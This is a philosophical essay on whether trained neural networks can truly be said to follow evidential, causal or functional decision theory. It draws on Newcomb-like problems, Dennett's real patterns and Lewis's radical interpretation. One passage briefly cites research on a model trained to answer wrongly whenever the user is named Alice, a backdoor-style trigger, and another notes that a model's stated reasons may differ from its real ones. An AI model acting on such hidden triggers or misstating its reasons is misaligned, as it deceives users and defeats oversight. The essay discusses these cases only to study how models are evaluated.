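# Realism and interpretationism about ascribing decision theories to neural networks

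## What is being said when a neural network is called evidential or causal?

A decision theory is a rule that picks an act based on what an agent believes and wants. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have argued mainly over two such rules. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act that would be evidence of the best expected outcome. According to causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act that it can expect to cause the best outcome. The two rules usually pick the same act, but they differ in Newcomb-like problems, where an act is evidence about something it does not cause, such as a prediction somebody has already made or what a copy of the agent does.

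Researchers now describe trained neural networks, especially language models, as following evidential or causal decision theory. People disagree about what would make such a description, or ascription, true. Interpretationists hold that an ascription is correct when it makes the network's behavior predictable and intelligible. Realists hold that facts about the network's internal workings must also support it.

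The disagreement can arise because of how neural networks are made. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a language model, the input encodes a text and the output is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text. The arithmetic contains a vast number of adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets by nudging each one in whatever direction improves a score. Engineers choose the data and the score, but they don't write any code for weighing the evidence that an act provides.

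Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a policy as a function from the history so far to the next action, and they derive the policies of their evidential and causal agents from explicit formulas. With a trained network, we already have the function and must ask which formula, if any, to ascribe to it.

### Three formulas that differ in one term

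EDT, CDT and a more recent rival, functional decision theory (FDT), all tell an agent to maximize expected utility. For each available act a, the agent goes through the possible states of the world s, multiplies the utility u(a, s) of doing a in s by a probability for s, and adds up the products. The act with the highest total wins. Lightly simplified, the versions that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give are:

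EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(my procedure outputs a)) × u(a, s)

The formulas differ only in the probability they use. EDT's P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely s is among the cases where the agent does a, whatever the reason for the connection. CDT's P(s | do(a)) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and it requires a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate a, the agent sets the act to a, ignores every arrow that leads into the act, and updates only the act's effects. Anything that the act is only evidence for keeps the probability it had before. As Everitt and colleagues point out, when the act cannot influence a hidden state s, the only difference is that EDT weights s by P(s | a) and CDT weights it by P(s).

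FDT intervenes on the output of the procedure that produces the act, instead of on the act itself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same sum for the same inputs though neither affects the other. An agent and an accurate predictor of that agent are related in a similar way, so if we imagine the agent's procedure giving a different output, we should imagine a different prediction too. FDT therefore keeps correlations that run through the procedure and drops those that are merely statistical. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes FDT as CDT's formula with more of the world counted as downstream.

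FDT is also the least developed of the three. If a procedure outputs one act on a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to output another, so the agent has to suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for drawing the graph that such a supposition needs. They mention a version in which the agent conditions on the procedure's output instead of intervening on it, but that version is also undefined. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that in ordinary mathematical reasoning everything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would license any conclusion. This is a particular problem for ascriptions, because nobody can compare a network's choice with FDT's recommendation without being able to work out what FDT recommends. The cases below avoid the problem only because it is fairly obvious in each of them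 what depends on the procedure.

When every correlation between an act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects, all three probabilities are equal, so the rules recommend the same act. Seeing a network book the cheapest flight therefore gives no evidence about which rule it follows. The evidence has to come from choices where an act is correlated with something it doesn't affect.

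### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that gave the family its name, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

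The evidential values are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their evidential calculation. That is a slip, and their functional calculation has the right number.)

In CDT, the probability p that the opaque box is full is fixed, because the choice comes too late to change it. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. FDT gives the same values as EDT here, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, because if the agent's procedure had produced a different output, the prediction would have been different too.

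One-boxing has the higher evidential value even with a far less accurate predictor, as long as she is right with probability above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the structure is fairly common. Spouses predict whether their partners will be faithful, and employers predict whether their employees can be trusted, often with accuracy well above chance. A predictor with access to an AI system's source code might do better still.

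The word "evidential" can be ambiguous, because some defenders of EDT refine the theory in ways that can lead it to recommend two-boxing. One example is Ellery Eells's "tickle defense", on which an agent who notices her own inclinations already has any evidence her act could provide. Below, "EDT" means the plain formula without such refinements.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, one agent's act is evidence about another's. Two copies of the same agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets +2 and the cooperator gets −1. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note about the language model Kimi K2.6, uses these payoffs. The case is a thought experiment for humans, but anyone can stage it for a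 language model by running the same weights twice on the same prompt.

Suppose that the two acts match with probability p, whichever act the agent chooses. Then EDT compares:

Cooperate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Defect: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p

EDT recommends cooperating when 2p − 1 > 2 − 2p, that is, when p > 3/4. At a 90% match, cooperation is worth 0.8 and defection 0.2. At a 70% match, cooperation is worth 0.4 and defection 0.6, so EDT recommends defecting. The common shorthand that "EDT cooperates with copies" is therefore true only of copies that are similar enough. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) add one point to every payoff, which doesn't change the threshold, and judge it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches 90% of the time.

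CDT holds fixed the probability q that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is therefore better by one point for every value of q, even when the agent is certain that the copy will make the same choice. FDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy. If the match is looser, FDT's recommendation depends on how much of the correlation comes from a shared procedure. If all of it does, the threshold for cooperating is again 3/4.

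Language models usually draw their outputs at random from the probabilities they compute, so two copies can have the same probability of cooperating and still act differently. If an agent knew that probability exactly, its own act would give it no further evidence about the copy's, and plain EDT would recommend defection. The evidential argument for cooperating therefore requires the agent to be unsure how it and its copy typically choose, so that its own choice is evidence about the copy's.

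### XOR blackmail

EDT and FDT agree in both cases so far, at least when the copy is close. They disagree in XOR blackmail. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", one or the other but not both.) A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites. An infestation would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true and how she would respond to a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter, which explains the whole arrangement, only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter arrives, and she must decide whether to pay.

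Given the letter, paying implies there are no termites, so EDT puts the loss from paying at $1,000. Refusing implies there are termites, so EDT puts the loss from refusing at $1,000,000 and recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the tickle defense does not help, because an evidential agent with perfect self-knowledge would still pay.

CDT uses the probability of termites given that the letter has come, and paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Paying costs an extra $1,000 whatever that probability is, so CDT recommends refusing. FDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. A different output from the owner's procedure would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites.

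The two policies can also be compared from a point before any letter goes out. Let t be the prior probability of termites. An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when her house is sound, so she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and $1,000 with probability 1 − t. An owner whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when she has termites, and she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and nothing otherwise. The payer's expected loss is larger by (1 − t) × $1,000. With t at 1%, that is $10,990 against $10,000. (Levinstein and Soares arrive at a gap of a full $1,000, because their sum charges the payer even in the case where termites are present and no letter comes.)

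The gap is small here only because the demand is small. In the original version, which Soares and Fallenstein call "Evidential Blackmail", a trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender asks for $100 million. By the same reasoning, a program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

A defender of EDT can reply that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose a million. That is true, but it's because the owner's policy determines which houses get letters, not which houses have termites. Isaacs and Levinstein think the case supports David Lewis's charge that EDT amounts to "managing the news", although they prefer their own example, which needs no exotic predictor.

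| | Newcomb's problem, 99% predictor | Twin dilemma, near-perfect match | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | cooperate | pay |
| CDT | two-box | defect | refuse |
| FDT | one-box | cooperate | refuse |

If a network one-boxes and cooperates with its copies, those choices fit EDT and FDT equally well. They don't justify calling the network evidential, unless "evidential" just means "not causal", as it sometimes does.

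### Endorsing, choosing and computing

Even with the recommendations worked out, "this network is evidential" can mean at least three things.

Calling a network evidential can mean that it endorses EDT when asked. DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, tests for this among other things. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of its items are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers and test, for instance, whether a model can work out what a decision theory recommends. The other 130 are attitude questions about what the model itself favors. A model with any attitude could score high on the capability questions, just as a committed causal theorist can explain why EDT recommends one-boxing.

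Calling a network evidential can also mean that it chooses as EDT recommends. This is a claim about what the network does when it faces the boxes or the copy, and usually about its dispositions, meaning what it would do in given circumstances, even if they never arise. EDT recommends a choice only relative to probabilities and utilities, so saying that a choice agrees with EDT already attributes some beliefs and goals to the network.

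Or it can mean that the network computes its choice in EDT's way. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the EDT formula can be read as a constraint on the probabilities an agent uses, as advice about how to think, or as a step-by-step procedure that a person could carry out or a programmer could build into a machine. The third reading is the relevant one here. On their account, the agent keeps a model of the world and uses it to build a hypothetical for each act, a rough picture of how things would be if the agent did that. It then assigns each hypothetical a value and performs the act with the highest one. The theories differ in what the world-model contains and in how the agent gets from the model to the hypotheticals. Yudkowsky and Soares list an approximate probability distribution that a neural network represents as one form the world-model might take.

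In the twin dilemma, the computing claim about an evidential network is roughly that it has an internal representation of its copy's likely act, meaning a state that carries information about that act and that the network uses as such in producing its output. This representation takes one value when the network evaluates cooperating and another when it evaluates defecting, and the difference helps determine what the network does. In a network that computed causally, the estimate of the copy's act would be the same for both options.

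In most combinations, one of these claims can be true while another is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a causal theorist who thinks two-boxing is rational but also thinks it wise to cultivate, in advance, a disposition to one-box. If this works, the theorist endorses CDT but chooses as EDT recommends. A network whose training data contained thousands of discussions of Newcomb's problem might output "one box" because those words usually come next. It would choose as EDT recommends, at least in familiar wordings, without having evaluated anything. A network's stated reasons do not settle which claims are true of it either. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post reporting one person's trials, cautions that the reasons an AI gives may not be its actual reasons.

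Two agents can also make the same choice through different computations, so observing the choice alone doesn't show which computation produced it. A CDT agent and an FDT agent both refuse to pay when they receive the termite letter, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent concludes that it would still have received the letter and faced the same chance of termites, but would have $1,000 less. The FDT agent concludes that, if the house has termites, the letter would never have come.

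### Where interpretationists and realists part

Suppose a network has one-boxed, cooperated with close copies and paid in response to the termite letter in every variant anyone has tried, and nobody has looked inside it. Is it evidential?

Interpretationists hold that to follow a decision theory is to be best interpreted as following it. If evidential decision theory (EDT), together with sensible assumptions about beliefs and goals, fits the network's behavior well and better than rival theories do, then the network follows EDT. The view draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, how the network arrives at its choices is a separate question, and the answer could not show that the ascription was false. Instrumentalists make the weaker claim that the ascription is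 useful for prediction but states no further fact about the network.

A realist will say that it is too early to tell whether the network is evidential or causal. The record of its choices supports the choosing claim, but the realist also wants to know whether suitable internal facts produce those choices, as the computing claim or something close to it would require.

Neither realists nor interpretationists need a view on whether EDT is the correct theory of rational choice. A convinced causal theorist can take either position on whether some network is evidential. People who test language models use both ways of talking, mostly without defending either. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* says that, for dilemmas involving predictors, all that matters is whether models behave like FDT agents in general, which is close to the interpretationist's standard. A 2026 post with a similar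 aim, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, investigates "what decision theory, if any, was driving their choices". The words "if any" and "driving" fit realism better, since they allow that a model's choices could match a theory that plays no part in producing them.

Realists need to say what counts as "something close" to the formula, since they cannot reasonably require the formula itself. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody could solve their equations with a realistic world-model, one containing a variable for every belief. A realist who insisted on the full calculation would have to conclude that no human being has ever followed EDT. So the requirement has to be looser, perhaps that the network treats its own act as evidence in some rough way and that this treatment affects the output. It is not obvious how loose the requirement can get before it becomes just a description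 of behavior.

Interpretationists also have to explain what makes one fitting interpretation better than another, because a good fit can be easy to find. Representation theorems in decision theory show that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, some probabilities and utilities make the agent look like an expected-utility maximizer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one very general theorem of this kind, James Joyce's, yields an evidential or a causal maximizer depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

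Suppose a network one-boxes and cooperates with its copies, but nobody has ever shown it a termite letter. A realist thinks its weights may already determine whether it follows EDT or FDT. An interpretationist can partly agree, because the network may well have a disposition to pay or to refuse, and that disposition is part of the behavior to be interpreted. If two networks shared all such dispositions and differed only in how they computed their answers, the interpretationist would give them the same label, but the realist might not.

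## When is the label correct if usefulness in prediction is the test?

Even if two networks that behave alike should get the same label, an interpretationist still has to say what makes that label correct. The usual answer starts from Dennett's intentional stance and also uses a method for interpreting strangers that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed in the 1970s.

### Three ways to predict a network

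In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores those details and assumes that the thing will perform its function. This is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs.

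All three strategies work on a language model to some degree. The nearest equivalent of the physical stance is to calculate the output probabilities from the weights and the exact prompt. Someone taking the design stance can guess that the model will complete half a recipe, because training rewarded plausible continuations of text. Someone taking the intentional stance can suppose that the model wants money and believes what the prompt says about a predictor, and use this to forecast which boxes it will take.

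Dennett holds that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behavior. On his view, having a particular belief just means that the interpretation that best predicts the system's behavior includes that belief. He does not discuss decision theories in the essay, but interpretationists about decision theories apply the same idea to rules of choice.

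One objection is that anyone who has the weights can run the network, and no interpretation will predict its outputs better than that. Nozick put a similar objection to Dennett about humans, imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone, without thinking of us as believers. Dennett replies that they would still miss something objective. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Likewise, someone who only ran a network could predict every output and not notice that a thousand differently worded prompts all pose Newcomb's problem, or that "just the opaque one" and "I'd leave the $1,000" are the same choice.

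The arithmetic also requires the exact prompt. In another of Dennett's examples, a human overhears one side of a phone call and predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can match this prediction only by calculating every near-collision on the route. A label like "evidential" should likewise let us predict how a network will act with a close copy of itself before anyone has written the prompt.

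### What makes a pattern real

People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett insists that whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he makes this more precise with pictures of 900 dots. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, and then adds random noise. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each black-or-white dot. If there is little noise, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. As the noise increases, the list grows, until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot record. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the item-by-item record, whether or not anyone has found that description.

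Using a short name doesn't avoid this problem. A sender could call a picture "F" and transmit one letter, but the receiver would need a code book covering every possible picture, and the names in such a code would be as long as the pictures. "Evidential" is also a short word, but predicting a choice from it requires a formula, beliefs and utilities, so an accurate measure of the description's length has to include them.

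The criterion doesn't depend on what produced the pattern. Dennett prints a second set of pictures, made by clustering black dots loosely around five centers and then repeatedly recoloring small windows of dots by majority vote until fairly sharp bars emerge. This process is almost the reverse of the original one, yet the results look much the same. Dennett argues that it can be rational to describe both sets simply as bars, even for someone who has good evidence about which process made which. By the same reasoning, a network's choices could have the pattern of EDT even if nothing inside it resembles the EDT formula. Dennett does expect some version of the idea that human brains contain sentence-like structures matching our beliefs to prove correct, but his account of what belief is doesn't depend on it.

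His example of a chess player in the Game of Life is even closer to a neural network. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbors, so anyone who applies the rule can predict every future state perfectly. In principle, one can build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would require tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. One can instead take the intentional stance and predict that the program will make White's best move. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less computation.

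Experiments can also test for patterns of this kind. Dennett points out that a "Free Lunch" sign draws bigger crowds in New York than in Tokyo, and that its meaning predicts the crowd better than its typography does. A similar experiment on a network could change the predictor's stated accuracy from 99% to 50% and, separately, change the characters' names. If the network is evidential, it should switch from one box to two when the accuracy changes, and changing the names should not affect its choice.

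### Solving for beliefs, desires and a rule together

Using the intentional stance requires ascribing both beliefs and desires, but behavior reflects the two together. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and hate getting wet, or expect sun and want shade. Davidson studied an extreme version of this problem, which he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter starts out knowing neither the speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs. *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter has to work out both simultaneously, and takes decision theory as a guide to how. The task is made feasible by a principle of charity, which Piers Rawling summarizes as the requirement that the interpreter treat the speaker as largely rational and as having largely true beliefs, at least about the immediate surroundings.

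In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must "solve for the rest". He is asking how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants, not how anyone could find out in practice. He proposes six constraints, two of which carry over easily to networks. Under his version of charity, the interpretation should give Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had with his evidence and training. Under the Rationalization Principle, whatever Karl does should have the highest expected utility among the actions available to him, given the beliefs and desires in the interpretation.

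In the procedure Lewis favors, the interpreter applies these two constraints first and treats Karl's speech as more behavior to make sense of. Likewise, an interpreter of a language model would treat the output "I favor EDT" as behavior to explain alongside the model's choices, without giving it special authority.

Lewis refers to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* for the details of expected utility, and Jeffrey's formula is now known as EDT. So Lewis's method holds the decision rule fixed and solves for beliefs and desires. Anyone who wants to know whether a network is evidential has to treat the rule as a third unknown.

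That makes the principle of charity more important. Suppose a prompt states that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the network two-boxes. The network could be a causal agent that believes the prompt, or an evidential agent that thinks the predictor is no more accurate than a coin flip. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with all the truths relevant to its goals that its experience has made available. The prompt gave the predictor's accuracy, so the causal reading is better, unless the network shows other signs of doubting what it reads.

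The interpreter also has to decide what she is interpreting. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a defective mass-produced pocket calculator. If a hardware state stores a number in working calculators of that model, we say it stores the number in the defective one too, even though it no longer plays its normal role there. So for Lewis, the best interpretation of an individual comes from the scheme that works best for its whole kind. A network's kind is less clear, because the same weights can run under thousands of different instructions and developers often train modified versions. If one modified version starts to two-box, it might be an odd member of a kind that follows evidential decision theory or the first member of a kind that follows causal decision theory. Lewis accepts that attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that they depend on a choice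 of kind that nothing settles.

Using this method doesn't make someone an interpretationist. Lewis himself thinks the best scheme should identify attitudes with physical states, which a realist would welcome.

### Counting bits on 1,000 choices

Dennett's criterion and Lewis's constraints combine into a procedure that one could carry out. It could start with a record of 1,000 choices between two options. Some would be Newcomb problems with predictors of varying accuracy, some would be twin dilemmas with copies of varying similarity, and some would be ordinary choices with no predictor or copy.

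1. Choose candidate beliefs, utilities and a rule. For example, the network believes what the prompt says, values money or points at face value, and follows EDT.
2. Work out what this package recommends in each of the 1,000 cases.
3. Count the bits needed to write down the network's actual choices with the package's help, and add the bits needed to describe the package.
4. Do the same for rival descriptions, including some that mention no decision theory. The lowest total wins.

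With no model, each choice takes one bit to encode, as a coin flip would, so the record takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose that the EDT package is right 95% of the time and gives its predictions a probability of 0.95. Each choice it predicts correctly then takes −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.074 bits, and each one it gets wrong takes −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.32 bits. The 950 correct predictions and 50 incorrect ones together take about 286 bits. If describing the package takes another 100 bits (an assumption, like the other description lengths here), the total is 386 bits, far below 1,000, so the record contains a real pattern.

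But a much cruder description might be shorter still, such as a rule to one-box or cooperate if the prompt contains words like "predictor" or "copy", and otherwise take the larger payoff. Suppose this keyword rule takes 30 bits to describe.

| Description | Accuracy | Bits for the choices | Bits for the description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| EDT package | 95% | 286 | 100 | 386 |
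| Keyword rule, less accurate | 90% | 469 | 30 | 499 |
| Keyword rule, more accurate | 94% | 327 | 30 | 357 |

The keyword rule is clearly worse than the EDT package at 90% accuracy but better at 94%, even though it still makes ten more mistakes at that level. The break-even point is a little above 93%.

Rivals like this are realistic. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Its behavior looks deceptive, but it is probably a trained response to a trigger rather than an attempt to make Alice believe something. To tell the two apart, Smith et al. recommend testing closely related prompts that change what a real deceiver would care about. In the twin dilemma, a new prompt could keep the word "copy" but lower the match from 90%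 to 70%. The EDT package then predicts defection, while the keyword rule still predicts cooperation. If the record contained only standard Newcomb problems and the network always one-boxed, "always one-box" would fit perfectly and take only a few bits to state, so EDT could not score higher.

The result also depends on how much data there is. The length of a description is fixed, but the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes grows with the record. At 94% accuracy, the keyword rule needs about 0.041 more bits of correction per choice than the EDT package. The package's description is 70 bits longer, so its total becomes shorter after about 1,700 choices, if both accuracies hold. It would be odd to say that the network followed a keyword rule for the first 1,700 choices and EDT afterwards, when nothing about it had changed. A sensible interpretationist will say that the record is only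 a sample, and that the correct label is the one that best fits all of the network's dispositions.

A further problem is that, with enough data, accuracy outweighs everything else. The most accurate description of a network is the list of its weights. With 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, that list takes 1.6 trillion bits, but it makes no mistakes about a network that always gives its most probable answer. After roughly 5.6 trillion choices, it would beat the EDT package, even though it doesn't mention a decision theory. So shortness cannot be the whole test. In the case of brains, Dennett grants that neuroscience is bound, in the limit, to predict more than talk of beliefs does, but he thinks such a cumbersome description may not be worth using. For him, how much accuracy to trade for convenience depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the predictor can put in. That is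 reasonable advice for making forecasts, but it works less well as part of an account of what makes an ascription true.

The result also depends on the assumption that the EDT package takes 100 bits to describe. If it took 70, it would beat even the more accurate keyword rule, by a single bit. The length of the description depends on what the interpreter already knows. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a coauthor base their criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other information. EDT takes few bits to describe to someone who has a decision theory textbook at hand. Small margins therefore mean little, but a gap of several hundred bits would be hard to explain by differences in what interpreters already know.

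Computer scientists have built related measures. *Agents and Devices* (Laurent Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a system either as a device, by specifying how its inputs map to outputs, or as an agent, by specifying what it optimizes. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from behavior alone, the probability that the system is an agent, and illustrates this with objects moving around a small grid. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (Matt MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. On a simple version of that measure, the EDT package above would score about 0.71 bits per choice out of a possible 1. Both papers measure goal pursuit in general, so testing for EDT in particular would require building the competing formulas into their measures and supplying Newcomb-like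 cases.

### Is the label literally true?

Suppose the EDT package predicts much better than its rivals. People who agree that it is useful can still disagree about whether "the network is evidential" is true.

An instrumentalist thinks that ascribing a decision theory to a network is only a useful tool for prediction, like treating a planet as a single point. On this view, nothing makes the ascription literally true.

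A fictionalist thinks that the sentence belongs to a game of make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the text chatbots produce is literally meaningless, because no communicative intentions lie behind it, but that users treat it as meaningful within a pretense and can learn real things that way. Similarly, someone who says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot tells the listener where Crotone is. Mallory applies this view only to chatbots' words and keeps it separate from the question of whether a network contains representations. If the view were extended to decision theories, "the network is evidential" would be literally untrue but the right thing to imagine, because of how the network behaves.

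Interpretationists proper count the sentence as literally true. For them, once the interpretation has won, no further question remains.

Dennett, who calls his view "mild realism", agrees about literal truth and adds that the pattern is there whether or not anyone looks for it, so a network could be evidential before anyone had tested it. He denies that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He allows that two rival interpretations might fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. When asked whether his view is instrumentalism or realism, he replies that the view is clearer than either label.

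David Chalmers proposes a more cautious view, quasi-interpretivism, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). On this view, a system that can be interpreted as believing something has at least a "quasi-belief", and whether it has a real belief is left open. If a network can be interpreted as evidential, "the network is quasi-evidential" would be literally true, and someone could use that label to make forecasts without deciding whether the network is really evidential.

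In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) is a realist about agency who uses Dennett's test, as interpretationists do, but treats passing it as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. If we cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, List takes this as evidence that it really is one, just as the success of explanations in terms of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. If the EDT package did better than its rivals, that would then be a good reason to call the network evidential, but the ascription could still be false.

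### Interpreting language models

Interpretationists have so far applied their view to whether language models have beliefs and desires at all. A model must have both to follow a decision theory in the ordinary sense.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with a rival description that mentions no beliefs. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already written. They defend the view by arguing that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from the training text. But when a model makes up a new name for something it has just invented, the name can't inherit its reference from training text that never used it that way. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain this case easily, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism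 is true, there is evidence that language models have them. They stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness, intelligence or a particular internal state corresponding to each belief.

Their argument has the same structure as the comparison between EDT and the keyword rule, since both depend on behavior that the simpler description predicts poorly. But it assumes interpretationism, so it gives a realist no reason to change their view.

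Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a planning routine. One of these agents, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of organizing a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little would connect this long list of conversations without the goal. Replacing a long list with one goal is the kind of compression Dennett has in mind. But the goal was also written in the agent's initial description, which fed into its planning, so many realists could accept the same ascription. The case supports ascribing goals to language agents, but it doesn't favor either account of what makes the ascription true.

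List thinks we already have good reason to treat many AI systems as agents, and considers an objection that also matters for decision theories. A language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, which suggests that it has no stable attitudes. Such inconsistency appears as errors in the bit count. If it is severe enough, no decision theory will compress the record much, and the interpretationist should conclude that the network follows none.

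### Do thermostats qualify too?

Critics often object that this test is too easy to pass. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett gives a worse case, in which we always correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there.

Dennett excludes the lectern because the interpretation gains us nothing, since we already knew it wouldn't move and picked its beliefs and desires to match. He mostly accepts that the thermostat qualifies. It has a few belief-like states, though they are hardly about heat, since the same device connected differently could control the water level in a tank. As it gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer interpretations of its states work. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which real belief begins.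 He also concludes that rich, flexible behavior severely constrains what a system can be like inside, so his test depends on internals more than it first appears to.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read interpretationists like Dennett as setting a stricter test, on which ascribing beliefs to a system is correct only when it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests that such an explanation might be better because it unifies behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases, but we can explain them all by saying that the animal wants food. A thermostat's behavior already has one simple mechanical explanation, so ascribing beliefs and desires to it would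 not unify anything further.

The higher bar is the natural one for decision theories, because counting bits already applies it. The rule "switch on below 65 degrees" predicts the thermostat perfectly and takes very few bits to state. A package of beliefs, utilities and EDT would predict it just as well but take more bits, so the rule is the better description. Even if we had to ascribe a decision theory, we would have no reason to choose EDT over CDT, because a thermostat never faces a choice in which an act is evidence about something the act doesn't cause. A giant table of stored answers would be a harder case, since there may be no short rule that describes it. But a thermostat can have beliefs by the more generous standard without following a decision theory, and so can a language model whose choices fit a keyword rule, even if it explains Newcomb's problem well.

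## Can a network's choices settle which decision theory it follows?

Counting bits only compares the packages of beliefs, utilities and rules that an interpreter thinks of. An interpretationist would like a guarantee that a rich enough record of choices rules out all but one package. Representation theorems in decision theory seem to offer this.

### What the theorems prove

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe a typical theorem. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale, represent the agent as maximizing expected utility. One common axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, an agent's choices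 seem to fix its beliefs and desires without any need to look inside the agent.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts with a set of states of the world and a set of consequences, and defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The theorem gives a unique probability function, but someone first has to pick states that the agent regards as independent of its acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, object that picking these states assumes part of what the interpreter is trying to find out.

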